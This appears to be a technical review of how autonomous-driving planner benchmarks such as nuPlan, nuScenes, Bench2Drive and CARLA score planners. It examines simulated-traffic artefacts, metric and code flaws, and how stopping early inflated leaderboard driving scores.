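Learned planners lost most on the sub-scores for time to collision, progress, comfort and at-fault collisions, all of which depend on other drivers. Their sub-scores for staying on the road and within the speed limit hardly changed. However, overall scores fell less or even rose in lane changes, turns at intersections and pickup zones, so many planners evidently handle other cars better there than tests with IDM traffic had suggested. The effect wasn't limited to learned planners and was largest for the rule-based IDM planner, whose score rose by up to 12%. It had scored lower among IDM cars because neither side responds to a vehicle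 in the next lane until it appears in front.

### Rare scenarios and crowded lane changes

Hallgarten and colleagues searched Val14 for lane changes that PDM-Closed had failed to negotiate and found none, because following the route never required a lane change. They therefore built interPlan, which has 80 scenarios. Fifty cover construction zones, accidents, jaywalkers and parked vehicles, and the other 30 set a destination that requires lane changes in light, medium or dense traffic. Some of the added cars brake only once the ego vehicle has fully entered their lane. A planner that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero.

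PDM-Closed still came first with 42, while plain IDM scored 31 and the best learned planners scored 25. The order of the other planners changed more. GameFormer, which had scored 75 on Val14, scored 11, below PDM-Open's 25. Later planners, including Mosaic, have passed PDM-Closed. Le Large and colleagues report that Mosaic scores 29.8 on avoiding crashed cars, while each of its two component planners scores zero alone.

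Hagedorn and colleagues ran the 30 lane changes again with SMART cars. Each cell gives the score in IDM traffic, then in SMART traffic.

| Planner | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| IDM | 63 → 59 | 62 → 58 | 63 → 53 |
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |
| DTPP | 65 → 58 | 66 → 56 | 73 → 24 |
| PlanTF | 50 → 34 | 41 → 37 | 74 → 42 |
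| PlanCNN | 46 → 56 | 68 → 12 | 61 → 0 |
| Diffusion Planner | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |

The paper describes rule-based planners as degrading smoothly and learned ones as failing abruptly. PlanCNN and DTPP fit that description, but Diffusion Planner scored higher with SMART-controlled cars in the two busier settings. Each score is an average over only ten scenarios, so one scenario can change it by up to ten points.

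The smooth decline is also less impressive than it looks. In Hallgarten and colleagues' tests with IDM cars, PDM-Closed and the IDM planner had no collisions in the 30 lane-change scenarios and scored about 62, but they never reached the goal lane. A version of IDM with a rule for changing lanes reached it 52% of the time and averaged only 54. A planner can thus score higher by staying in its lane than by changing lanes with some risk. Staying is often right in dense traffic, where a safe gap may never open, but it doesn't show that a planner can change lanes.

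SPDM, which extends PDM-Closed with paths into neighbouring lanes, represents the rule-based approach more fairly. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Driving is a Game* that SPDM scores 84.1 on the lane changes in IDM traffic but only 63.4 in SMART traffic, while PDM-Closed falls from 61.6 to 54.1. The ability to change lanes therefore adds 22 points in IDM traffic and 9 in SMART traffic. On Val14, SPDM loses only four points when the traffic changes from IDM to SMART.

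The paper's own planner, BIBeR, generates the same candidate paths but chooses among them by estimating how the ego vehicle and other drivers will respond to one another. It scores 70.0 on the lane changes in SMART traffic, 6.6 points more than SPDM, but slightly less than SPDM on Val14. Anticipating reactions seems to help when a manoeuvre depends on them.

### nuPlan-R

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into trajectories, to drive some of the surrounding vehicles. The software ranks the surrounding vehicles by distance, relative speed and difference in heading. The model drives only the highest-ranked ones, and the rest replay their recorded trajectories.

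The table gives scores on Test14-hard. The last column is for traffic that only replays its recording. Diffusion Planner's score in that column comes from Distelzweig and colleagues, and the other scores come from *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025).

| Planner | IDM traffic | nuPlan-R traffic | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
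| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 | 65.1 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76.1 | 67.4 | 66.0 |
| IDM | 62.3 | 57.5 | 56.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.8 | 75.7 | 76.0 |
| PlanTF | 60.3 | 73.4 | 69.7 |
| Log replay | 68.8 | 85.9 | 86.0 |

Scores fell for the rule-based and combined planners and rose for four of the five learned planners. The fifth, a network that plans from bird's-eye images, lost about a point. On Test14-random, an ordinary sample of scenarios, PDM-Closed fell only from 91.6 to 90.6, while Diffusion Planner rose from 83.2 to 88.5. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from IDM's simple behaviour.

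They also added a success rate, the share of scenarios with a score above zero, and an all-core pass rate, the share in which every core sub-score exceeds 0.5. On Test14-hard, PDM-Closed has a slightly higher success rate than PlanTF (80.9% against 79.4%) but a much lower all-core pass rate (46.7% against 67.3%). So PDM-Closed avoids outright failure about as often as PlanTF, but it more often does badly on some part of the driving.

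In both studies, PDM-Closed loses points when IDM traffic is replaced, but the results for imitation learners differ. On Test14-hard, Diffusion Planner loses 5 points in SMART traffic and gains 7 in nuPlan-R.

All six nuPlan-R scores are within four points of those in replayed traffic. The rule-based planners' scores therefore fall even when no other car reacts, so more realistic reactions can't explain the drop. PDM-Closed's lower score in replayed traffic also suggests that Test14-hard's designers chose the scenarios where it did worst in that traffic. If they did, any traffic that stays close to the recording will reproduce those failures.

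Simulated traffic can stay close to the recording and still be realistic. If the ego vehicle repeats the human's drive exactly, realistic traffic should often repeat its recorded behavior too. The human drive scores 85.9 in nuPlan-R, which indicates that the cars there do so. The same drive scores 64 in SMART traffic, possibly because SMART cars choose another plausible course, such as going first where the real driver waited, and a replayed ego vehicle can't respond.

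### Planners from several leaderboards in CARLA

A different simulator is a harder test of whether the planners' ranking carries over. In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025) ran eight planners in CARLA and scored them with the Leaderboard 2.1 formula. The first score column gives the average over four sets of routes, and the second gives the average over short individual scenarios.

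| Planner | Type | Routes | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | imitation, privileged | 75.1 | 53.0 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning, privileged | 74.4 | 42.8 |
| PDM-Lite | rules, privileged | 72.0 | 53.1 |
| TransFuser++ | imitation, camera and lidar | 53.6 | 55.9 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation, from nuPlan | 27.6 | 29.8 |
| InterFuser | imitation, camera and lidar | 25.4 | 25.5 |
| TCP | imitation, camera | 21.9 | 14.7 |
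| MTR with a controller | forecasting, from Waymo's data | 20.4 | 30.4 |

High rankings on one benchmark carried over poorly to another. Diffusion Planner, among the best imitation learners on nuPlan, scored far below the CARLA planners that, like it, receive true object positions. MTR, which won Waymo's 2022 motion prediction challenge, completed 89.8% of the route length with a controller added, but it broke so many rules that its driving score was 20.4.

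The comparison doesn't show whether rules or learning work better. PDM-Lite is a rule-based planner written for CARLA, whereas Diffusion Planner's network kept its nuPlan weights and received CARLA's maps and objects through a conversion layer. Diffusion Planner's scores ranged from 92.0 for a hazard at the side of the lane, where PDM-Lite scored 8.2, to 0.8 for leaving a parking space, where PDM-Lite scored 100. Some of the results may reflect software problems. TransFuser++ completed 97.5% of one set of routes and 4.6% of another, although both sets come from the same six towns.

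Among planners developed for CARLA, the rule-based one has no clear lead. Rule-based planning can also lose its lead on recordings other than nuPlan's. Zheng and colleagues, who built Diffusion Planner, collected 200 hours of driving by delivery vehicles in bicycle lanes and used nuPlan's software to score planners on it. The rule-based PDM-Closed got 81.0, while the learned planners PlanTF and Diffusion Planner got 90.9 and 92.1.

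### Learned traffic as another proxy

One can object that SMART only replaces one imperfect simulation with another. It was trained on the same nuPlan recordings as most of the planners, so it might favor planners that imitate those recordings, just as IDM traffic might favor PDM-Closed.

If that effect dominated, imitation learners' scores should have fallen least in SMART traffic, but on Val14 they fell most. In nuPlan-R their scores rose, as the objection predicts, though the similarity to replayed traffic also explains the gain. A subtler version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Distelzweig and colleagues compared a learned forecaster with PDM-Closed's assumption that every car holds its velocity. The assumption was more accurate over the next tenth of a second in both kinds of traffic, but its advantage was smaller in SMART traffic. This may be because SMART cars drive more like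 people, or because two networks trained on human driving resemble each other.

The evidence for SMART's realism also rests partly on how closely its traffic matches recordings. Hagedorn and colleagues report that its cars stay within 0.75 metres of their recorded positions on average over eight seconds, against 9.6 metres for IDM, and that it scores 0.76 on Waymo's realism measure, against IDM's 0.62. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) found that this measure can penalise a car for driving safely straight on where the recorded car turned into a car park. Where sensor noise makes recorded cars appear to collide, models that repeat the collision score higher.

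Learned traffic can also cause accidents. In Chang and colleagues' tests on Waymo data, their version of SMART had a collision rate of 0.17 and an off-road rate of 0.13. Some of the points lost by planners in SMART traffic may therefore reflect SMART's mistakes rather than the planners' own.

Chang and colleagues trained a traffic model by letting simulated cars practise among copies of themselves while a learned model kept them close to human behaviour. They scored 38 planners in this traffic and found that the scores correlated less with replayed-traffic scores than did scores from a model trained only by imitation. They interpret the lower correlation as a sign that their traffic reacts more realistically. But noise would also lower the correlation, so the result is stronger evidence that the choice of traffic affects scores than evidence of which traffic is right. *Artificial Intelligence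 for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, lists this kind of sensitivity to the set-up as a weakness of nuPlan and similar benchmarks. None of these studies checks its scores against driving on real roads.

### How much of the lead came from the traffic

The table shows PDM-Closed's lead over Diffusion Planner in points, calculated from the scores that Zheng, Distelzweig, Peng and their colleagues report. A negative number means PDM-Closed is behind.

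| Test set | Replayed | nuPlan-R | IDM | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 3.0 | – | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| Test14-random | 0.9 | 2.2 | 8.7 | – |
| Test14-hard | −10.9 | −8.4 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| interPlan lane changes | – | – | 35.6 | 24.3 |

PDM-Closed's lead on Val14 grew slightly when SMART cars replaced IDM cars, whereas it should have shrunk if the shared formula had produced it. PDM-Closed is well ahead whenever the traffic departs from the recording, whichever model controls the cars, and has little or no lead when the traffic stays close to the recording. This again suggests that imitation learners cope badly with traffic unlike their training data, which is a real weakness in a planner.

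On this evidence, hardly any of PDM-Closed's lead over imitation learners on Val14 comes from IDM in particular. But if nuPlan-R is closer to real traffic than SMART is, about three quarters of the lead on ordinary scenarios (8.7 points down to 2.2) was an artefact of the simulation. Which of the two is closer depends on how strongly real drivers would respond to a planner that drives differently from the recorded human, and nobody has measured that here.

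The clearest artefact is in lane changes, where SPDM lost 21 points once the other cars stopped following IDM. Better learned planners have reduced PDM-Closed's lead more than different traffic has. CaRL had caught up before anyone changed the traffic. On Test14-hard, *G2DP* reports an imitation learner that beats Diffusion Planner by 8.4 points in IDM traffic, which puts it about two points ahead of PDM-Closed.

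## Safety and comfort measures that improve while driving does not

Benchmarks also report measures that each count one kind of bad event, such as a collision, a crossing of the road edge or a jolt. A planner can score well on one of these measures without driving well, because it can avoid one kind of bad event by causing another or by hardly moving.

### UniAD's post-processing

Before UniAD outputs its network's trajectory, an optimisation step meant to prevent collisions shifts the planned positions away from where UniAD predicts other vehicles will be. Li and colleagues tested the released model with and without this step.

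| UniAD | L2 (m) | Collision rate (%) | Plans crossing the road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without post-processing | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.72 |
| With post-processing | 0.77 | 0.51 | 7.83 |

The step lowers the collision rate by 0.11 percentage points, or about six of the 5,119 plans in the test. It also sends about 310 more plans across the road edge, more than 50 for every collision it prevents. (These counts are approximate, because the rates are averages over horizons of 1, 2 and 3 seconds.)

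The optimiser uses the predicted positions of vehicles but not the position of the road edge. In one scene Li and colleagues show, it moves the plan away from the oncoming lane and into the road boundary. The optimiser improved the collision rate but made the plans worse overall. Li and colleagues describe the collision rate as open to manipulation by post-processing, which suggests intent, but nothing in their evidence supports that. Keeping a plan away from other vehicles is a reasonable aim, and the usual metrics didn't include the road edge.

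UniAD's optimisation step may not even reduce collisions. When Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) removed it from their own retrained UniAD in *PARA-Drive*, the collision rate fell from 0.40% to 0.16%. They report that the optimiser often produces zigzag paths when several objects are close.

Pedestrians may explain much of the disagreement. UniAD's optimiser avoids only vehicles, so it may move some plans into the path of pedestrians while steering them away from vehicles. In Weng and colleagues' test, UniAD's collision rate rises from 0.08% to 0.40% when collisions with pedestrians are included. But the two studies also used different trained models and counted collisions differently, so this explanation is only a guess.

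### How counting rules change the published figures

To test for collisions, the nuScenes software divides a top-down map of the scene into square cells and marks the cells that other road users occupy. It then places a box for the ego vehicle at each planned position and checks for overlap. Research groups have implemented these steps differently.

The usual cells are half a metre wide, so a car that passes 30 centimetres from another can appear to hit it. Zhai and colleagues found that 2% of the recorded human drives in the validation set count as collisions with these cells, although none of the real cars hit anything. With cells of 0.6 metres, the figure rose to 3%.

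The older software also keeps the ego vehicle's box pointing in its initial direction, even when the plan turns. Weng and colleagues measured a false-collision rate of 0.38% for the human drives under UniAD's rules, higher than the 0.31% collision rate that UniAD's designers published for their planner. Turning the box with the vehicle reduced the human drives' rate to 0.32%, and cells of 10 centimetres reduced it to zero. When researchers score planners, they skip the moments at which the human drive "collides". This removes some false collisions, but presumably also many moments when another road user is very close.

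Averaging affects collision rates as well as L2. Suppose a plan hits a car after 2.5 seconds and still overlaps it at 3 seconds. VAD's convention averages over the six time steps, so it counts the plan as one third of a collision at the 3-second horizon. UniAD's convention checks only the position at 3 seconds and counts a full collision, but it would miss a plan that drives through a pedestrian at 2.5 seconds and is clear of them by 3. Li and colleagues count a collision if the plan has hit anything up to that point, which seems right because later driving can't undo a real crash.

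Weng and colleagues show how much these choices matter by converting VAD's results from its own rules to UniAD's, one step at a time.

| Planner and rules | L2 (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VAD, its own rules | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| VAD, without averaging over time | 1.22 | 0.51 |
| VAD, also with UniAD's handling of incomplete recordings | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| VAD, also without pedestrians (now UniAD's rules) | 1.07 | 0.38 |
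| UniAD, its own rules | 1.08 | 0.27 |

The third row concerns plans made near the end of a 20-second scene, where less than three seconds of human driving remain for comparison. VAD's rules exclude these plans, while UniAD's rules include them and count each missing step as zero error, which lowers the average error.

In the original papers, VAD appears to beat UniAD, with an L2 error of 0.72 metres against 1.03 and a collision rate of 0.21% against 0.31%. When both are scored under the same rules, the L2 difference shrinks to about a centimetre and UniAD has fewer collisions.

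The order changes again under the rules that Weng and colleagues propose, which use a fine grid, rotate the car's box as it turns, and include pedestrians. UniAD then has a collision rate of 0.40%, VAD 0.30%, and AD-MLP, which has no perception, 0.20%. On the 686 moments with a command other than to keep going forward, the rates are 0.15%, 0.34% and 0.94%, respectively. This puts AD-MLP last, as one would expect of a planner without perception, but these rankings are fragile because even 0.94% of 686 is only about six plans.

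Papers have dealt with the mismatch in different ways. *ActiveAD* (Lu et al., 2024) prints a dash in place of UniAD's collision rate because that rate leaves out pedestrians. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) lists the same UniAD model with a collision rate of 0.31% under one convention and 0.12% under the other.

One row of that paper's table also shows how combining results from different papers can mislead. It pairs UniAD's published collision rate of 0.31%, which includes post-processing, with the road-edge rate of 1.72% that Li and colleagues measured without it. A reader would conclude that UniAD does well on both, but the post-processing meant to lower the collision rate greatly raises the road-edge rate.

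Conventions still differ in 2026, and *ExploreVLA* (2026) gives L2 errors of 0.44 and 0.77 metres for the same model, depending on the convention. Look's lattice planner collides less often than UniAD's planner under Li and colleagues' rules (0.14% against 0.53%) but more often under UniAD's own rules (0.75% against 0.28%). Most of the lattice planner's collisions under UniAD's rules come from two scenes in which the ego vehicle is standing still and the coarse test puts its box in the wrong place. *MOVER* treats every difference in collision counts as only a hint of which method collides less, which is sensible when a few plans can change the ranking.

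### The curb collision rate

Li and colleagues introduced the road-edge measure, which they call the curb collision rate, because L2 and checks for collisions with other road users barely penalise plans that leave the road. The software draws the mapped road edges on a grid of 10-centimetre cells and counts the plans that touch an edge. Some mapped edges are drivable, so human drivers occasionally cross them too.

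The curb collision rate does detect failures that the other measures miss. The planner that goes straight at its current speed crosses the road edge in 8.62% of its plans, compared with 2.93% for Ego-MLP and 1.59% for UniAD with full ego status. When Li and colleagues taught their BEV-Planner to recognise lanes and road edges, its L2 error and overall collision rate got worse, but its curb collision rate fell from 4.26% to 2.60%.

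Weng and colleagues got a matching result with similar measures when they removed the mapping task from a modified UniAD. L2 and collisions improved slightly, but the off-road rate rose from 0.32% to 0.71% and the share of positions outside the human's lane rose from 1.20% to 3.03%.

But the curb collision rate can also miss bad driving. When Li and colleagues tested VAD's reliance on ego status by setting its speed input to zero, VAD planned to stay almost where it was, and a car that barely moves is unlikely to hit a curb.

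| Speed given to VAD | L2 (m) | Collision rate (%) | Curb collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Half | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |
| Zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 |

The stationary plans score best of the three on the curb measure because a car that doesn't move can't leave the road. Li and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. Halving the speed didn't improve the score, so slower plans don't necessarily score better.

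The other two measures reveal the failure, though the collision rate may do so only because the recorded traffic doesn't react. A car that was following the human driver at a safe distance will drive into an ego vehicle that stays put. On an empty road, a stationary plan would also have a perfect collision rate.

The mix of scenes can hide failures here too. Blanking the cameras of the VAD version without ego status left its curb collision rate unchanged, at 3.82% before and 3.81% after. In turns, the rate nearly doubled, from 9.13% to 17.6%. On straights it fell from 3.05% to 1.69%, because the blinded planner mostly went straight ahead, and straights make up 87% of the test. (The paper's table has the headings for turns and straights the wrong way round, as its text and the overall averages show.)

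### Bench2Drive's comfort score

Standing still can look good in open-loop tests, perhaps because the plans never have to reach a destination. In Bench2Drive's closed-loop test, a planner that stood still failed to complete its route, but its comfort score rose with every second it stood there.

Bench2Drive's comfort score is based on nuPlan's comfort check, which sets limits on six quantities: forward and sideways acceleration, turning rate, yaw acceleration (how fast the turning rate changes), and two versions of jerk (how fast acceleration changes). According to Karnchanachari and colleagues, a drive that exceeds any limit gets zero for comfort. Almost every planner would fail this test over a whole Bench2Drive route, so the benchmark's code splits each drive into one-second segments and reports the share that pass.

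In *Comfortably Stuck*, a group from BMW and two universities identified several errors in this code:

- The code assumes 10 measurements per second, but CARLA records 20, so the jerk values are off by a factor of two.
- It smooths over 7 measurements, or 0.35 seconds. nuPlan smooths acceleration over 0.8 seconds and calculates jerk over 1.5, and its limits assume this. With less smoothing, noise looks like jerk.
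- nuPlan's limits for turning are in radians, but CARLA reports degrees. A bend taken at 10 degrees per second is 0.17 radians per second, and the code compares the 10 with a limit meant for the 0.17.
- For yaw acceleration, the code smooths the turning rate but never calculates how fast it changes.

It also smooths each segment separately, which distorts the values at both ends. The group writes that the wrong sampling rate inflates jerk, but their description implies the opposite, since dividing a change by 0.1 seconds when only 0.05 have passed halves the result. Together, the errors cause almost every segment in which the car moves to fail, while a stationary car passes. Few users can have known this, because *SimLingo* (2025) describes a different calculation, a test of averages over the full route.

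Even after the code is fixed, a stuck planner can score higher than one that finishes the route. In an invented example, one planner drives for 10 seconds, then gets stuck and stands still for 90. Another finishes the route in 40 seconds, including 5 at a red light. Both drive smoothly for 60% of the time they are moving. If a bug makes every moving segment fail, the stuck planner scores 90% and the other 12.5%. With correct code, they score 96% and 65%. The stuck planner scores higher in both cases because a stationary car adds a passing segment every second.

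The group therefore divided each route into 100 equal segments and scored the share of driven segments that were comfortable throughout. Standing still then adds nothing to the score, and both planners in the example get about 60%. The group re-ran eight released models to compare the three versions, using corrected steering and route signals for UniAD and VAD instead of Bench2Drive's defaults.

| Model | Time stationary (%) | Original comfort | Comfort, code fixed | Comfort by distance | Driving score |
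|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 47.6 | 46.0 | 56.8 | 37.2 | 46.2 |
| UniAD | 45.7 | 39.3 | 79.1 | 72.9 | 37.6 |
| SimLingo | 32.2 | 31.7 | 36.8 | 25.9 | 87.7 |
| CaRL | 24.8 | 22.8 | 61.4 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| PDM-Lite | 20.4 | 22.8 | 32.6 | 35.8 | 96.6 |
| TFv6 | 19.8 | 19.6 | 26.0 | 29.2 | 94.5 |
| Orion | 23.1 | 14.8 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 23.5 | 50.3 | 87.2 |

VAD and UniAD have the highest original comfort scores and the lowest driving scores. Across the eight models, original comfort correlates with stationary time at r = 0.97. Fixing the code lowers the correlation to 0.66, and scoring by distance lowers it to 0.06.

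The correlation of 0.97 holds up even though eight models are a small sample. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.82 to 0.99, and for six of the models the original score is within 2.5 points of the percentage of time spent stationary, so the score was close to a measure of standing still. The correlation of 0.06 is much less certain, with an interval from about −0.67 to 0.74. The better argument for the distance-based score is how it works, and the group treats the low correlation only as confirmation that the change did what they intended.

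The correction also weakens the evidence that handling Bench2Drive's difficult scenarios requires a rough ride. The original comfort score falls as driving score rises (r = −0.73), but with the distance-based score the correlation is −0.42 and no longer statistically significant. The negative relationship disappeared when the group adjusted for how fast each model drives relative to traffic, though eight models are too few to rule out a weak one.

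Distance-based comfort still does not measure how well a planner drives. UniAD has the second-highest score of the eight planners, although it completes only 11% of its routes without an infraction. Its score reflects how smoothly it rides over the parts it drives, and a planner that gets stuck before the difficult part of a route never has to brake hard or swerve there. A planner that drove at walking pace would probably score well too.

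### What another measure can repair

The errors in Bench2Drive's code and the coarse cells on nuScenes are implementation problems. The metrics were defined reasonably but computed incorrectly, so better software fixes them. One-second comfort segments and the curb collision rate are flawed by definition, at least when used alone, because a stationary car passes them even if the code is correct.

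A second measure can make up for a flaw in the first one's design by catching what the first permits, but this depends on how the benchmark combines them. A stationary car also passes nuPlan's comfort check, but it gains nothing because nuPlan multiplies the whole score by zero when a planner makes less than 20% of the human's progress. Bench2Drive reports comfort separately from efficiency, which measures speed relative to traffic, so low efficiency doesn't lower the comfort score. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026), a companion paper by most of the same group, keeps efficiency and leaves comfort out.

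Every nuScenes plan starts from where the human driver was, so no number of added measures can show whether the planner would recover from its own mistakes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their curb measure has this limitation and that combining several open-loop metrics into one sound evaluation remains difficult.

Two easy checks would have found most of these faults before anyone published a ranking. The first is to score recorded human drives, which should pass a safety measure, but some failed the old collision test. The second is to score a car that never moves. It should fail, or at least gain no advantage, but it did well on both the curb collision rate and Bench2Drive's comfort score. Neither check would have exposed the problem with UniAD's post-processing, which Li and colleagues discovered through their new measure of road-edge crossings.

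## Stopping early to raise the CARLA driving score

Standing still improves a car's results on the curb and comfort measures, and on CARLA's Leaderboard 2.0 it could also raise the main score. Each infraction multiplies that score by a factor below 1, so a planner that collides often can lose more points to infractions over the next kilometre of a long route than it gains by driving it. Zimmerlin and colleagues calculated where such a planner should stop, programmed their own model to stop early, and proposed a scoring formula that would remove the benefit of doing so.

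### Where to stop

The calculation uses the route length L in kilometres, the fraction x of the route that the planner completes, and the infraction factor I, which is the average factor by which infractions multiply the score in each kilometre. *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning* (Zimmerlin, 2024), the master's thesis behind the paper, defines I as the product of the usual penalty factors, each raised to the number of such infractions per kilometre. A planner that hits one car per kilometre and commits no other infractions has I = 0.6. If it hits one every two kilometres, I is √0.6, or about 0.77.

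If infractions come at a steady rate, the infraction score after xL kilometres is I^(xL), and the driving score is

DS(x) ≈ 100 · x · I^(xL)

The slope of this curve is 100 · I^(xL) · (1 + xL · ln I), which is zero at

x = −1 / (L · ln I)

Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I = 0.43 for their model, TransFuser++ (TF++), from its infractions on the public validation routes. The official test routes average 10.295 kilometres. The best x is then 0.115, so the car should stop after 1.18 kilometres.

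| Distance driven (km) | Route completed (%) | Infraction score | Expected driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 0.66 | 3.2 |
| 1.18 | 11.5 | 0.37 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 29.1 | 0.08 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 48.6 | 0.015 | 0.7 |
| 10.295 | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The best stopping distance is −1/ln I kilometres, where I is the infraction score per kilometre, and it doesn't depend on the length of the route. The infraction score at that distance is 1/e, or about 0.37, so stopping early raises the driving score of any planner whose infraction score would fall below 0.37 by the end of the route. On routes of 10.295 kilometres, that includes every planner with I below 0.907. Two collisions with other cars over the whole route are enough, because each multiplies the infraction score by 0.6, which brings it down to 0.36. Even PDM-Lite, the privileged rule-based planner that produced TF++'s training data, averages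 an infraction score of only 0.44 on the validation routes.

### The same model with and without the stop

In the leaderboard entry, Zimmerlin set the stop at 1.5 kilometres instead of 1.18 because, judging by early submissions, the secret test routes had fewer staged incidents per kilometre than the validation routes. The software tracks the distance driven using the speed sensor and sets the target speed to zero when the car reaches the limit. After 180 seconds without any action, the test harness marks the car as blocked and ends the route, with no penalty beyond the lost distance. The stop also avoids Leaderboard 2.0's penalty for driving too slowly, which CARLA applies each time the car completes a quarter of the route.

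Zimmerlin and colleagues tested the stop on the 20 validation routes, which average 12.39 kilometres. The last two rows come from the thesis.

| Model | Programmed to stop | Route completed (%) | Infraction score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF++ | no | 68.5 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| TF++ | yes | 11.5 | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| TF++, not trained on the test town | no | 50.2 | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| TF++, not trained on the test town | yes | 10.9 | 0.34 | 3.73 |
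| TF++, thesis | no | 70.1 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| TF++, thesis | yes | 8.0 | 0.59 | 4.81 |

The stop multiplies the score by about five in the first pair, although the network is the same. (The paper gives the stopping distance in these runs as 1 kilometre, but 11.5% of the average route is 1.4 kilometres, which fits a stop at 1.5 better.)

The formula predicts the score fairly well when the car stops early, but far underestimates it when the car drives on. For a car that completes 68.5% of a 12.39-kilometre route, it predicts 0.05 points, whereas TF++ scored 0.96. One reason is that the formula uses the average number of infractions, while the benchmark averages the scores of separate routes. If a planner hits 2 cars on one route and 14 on another, its infraction scores are 0.36 and 0.0008, which average 0.18. An infraction score calculated from the average of 8 collisions would be 0.017.

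This also affects where to stop. If all of TF++'s infractions were collisions with cars and happened at random at a steady rate, the average score would be multiplied by 0.52 per kilometre instead of 0.43. The best stopping distance would then be 1.5 kilometres, which happens to be the distance Zimmerlin chose.

### Did the other leading entries stop early?

*CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the camera-based model that won the sensor track of the 2024 CARLA challenge with 6.87 points. The paper acknowledges that stopping early can maximise the score and that the model does this. The model stops after a set distance, but only when the steering is nearly straight, to avoid stopping in the middle of an intersection where other cars might hit it.

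They submitted the model with four stopping distances. It scored 3.93 at 1,300 metres, 4.49 at 1,800, 6.87 at 2,100 and 6.35 at 2,400, and they conclude that the stopping distance has a big effect on the score. Some of the difference is probably chance. The expected score barely changes near its peak, so moving the stop from 1,800 to 2,100 metres should change it by less than a tenth. When Renz and colleagues submitted the 2,100-metre version three times, it scored 5.5, 6.8 and 5.3. Its average of 5.87 was almost the same as the 2,400-metre version's 5.8.

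Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that all the good entries stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly", because none completed more than 18.1% of the route. The word "implicitly" covers planners that got stuck.

In *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture*, Zhang, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2024) report that their planner, Kyber-E2E, scored higher when it stopped early. Kyber-E2E won the map track of the 2023 CARLA challenge. When they removed the step that corrects detected objects against the map, false detections often stopped the car for good. Route completion on the validation routes fell from 39.0% to 8.6%, but the driving score rose from 1.99 to 2.45. They had expected a lower score and attribute the rise to the scoring formula. In their example, a car that drives 10% of a route and commits one infraction that halves its score gets 5, while a car that drives 40% and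 commits four such infractions gets 2.5.

Low route completion doesn't show that a team planned to stop early. The version of TF++ built for Leaderboard 1.0, which nobody had adapted to the new scenarios, completed only 8.5% and scored 0.58. The thesis also lists how often the harness declared each entry blocked. Combined with the distances driven, these figures imply that being blocked ended about 85% of runs for the two planners that stopped on purpose, and about 60% for LRM, the best sensor-track entry before the 2024 challenge. This statistic doesn't distinguish a stuck car from a programmed stop. Kyber-E2E's official runs have no blocked shutdowns, even though it completed only 8.5% of the route, so they must have ended some other way, perhaps through a timeout or a software error.

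Under the driving score formula, driving much further at these infraction rates would have lowered every leading entry's score. TF++ and CarLLaVA are the only entries for which the evidence supports the claim that the designers made their planners stop early for this reason.

### The normalised score and CARLA's new formula

Zimmerlin and colleagues propose replacing the infraction score with the infraction factor I itself:

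normalised score = route completion × I ≈ 100 · x · I

With a steady infraction rate, the infraction term I stays the same over any distance, so the score rises linearly and is highest at the end of the route. Normalising the score this way would raise all scores, so every penalty factor is also multiplied by 0.2, which lowers the factor for hitting a car from 0.6 to 0.12. In the thesis, the model that drives on gets a normalised score of 5.02 and the one that stops gets 0.98. The official score ranks them in the opposite order.

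The new formula depends on infractions being spread evenly along the route to remove the incentive to stop early. Suppose a car drives the first 5 kilometres of a 10-kilometre route cleanly and would hit one car per kilometre after that. If it stops halfway, it scores 50. If it finishes, it averages 0.5 collisions per kilometre over the whole route and scores 100 × 0.12^0.5, or 35. Without the extra factor of 0.2, finishing would score 77, which is better than stopping, so the rescaling brings back some of the incentive that the new formula was meant to remove.

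The normalised score also suits only long routes, because a single collision on a 150-metre route counts as almost seven collisions per kilometre. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) uses it for the long validation routes, where the paper's privileged planner scores 28.6, TF++ 4.94 and PDM-Lite 61.55. The paper reports the official driving score on two benchmarks with shorter routes.

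CARLA chose a different repair. By December 2024, according to *ETA* (2025), its test server had temporarily stopped accepting submissions, and Leaderboard 2.1 followed in March 2025, with penalties that add up instead of multiplying. *Safety2Drive* (2025), another driving benchmark, uses the same formula, and *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* still describes it as the current one in March 2026. If the penalties add up to k over a full route and come at a steady rate, the driving score is

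DS(x) = 100 · x / (1 + k · x)

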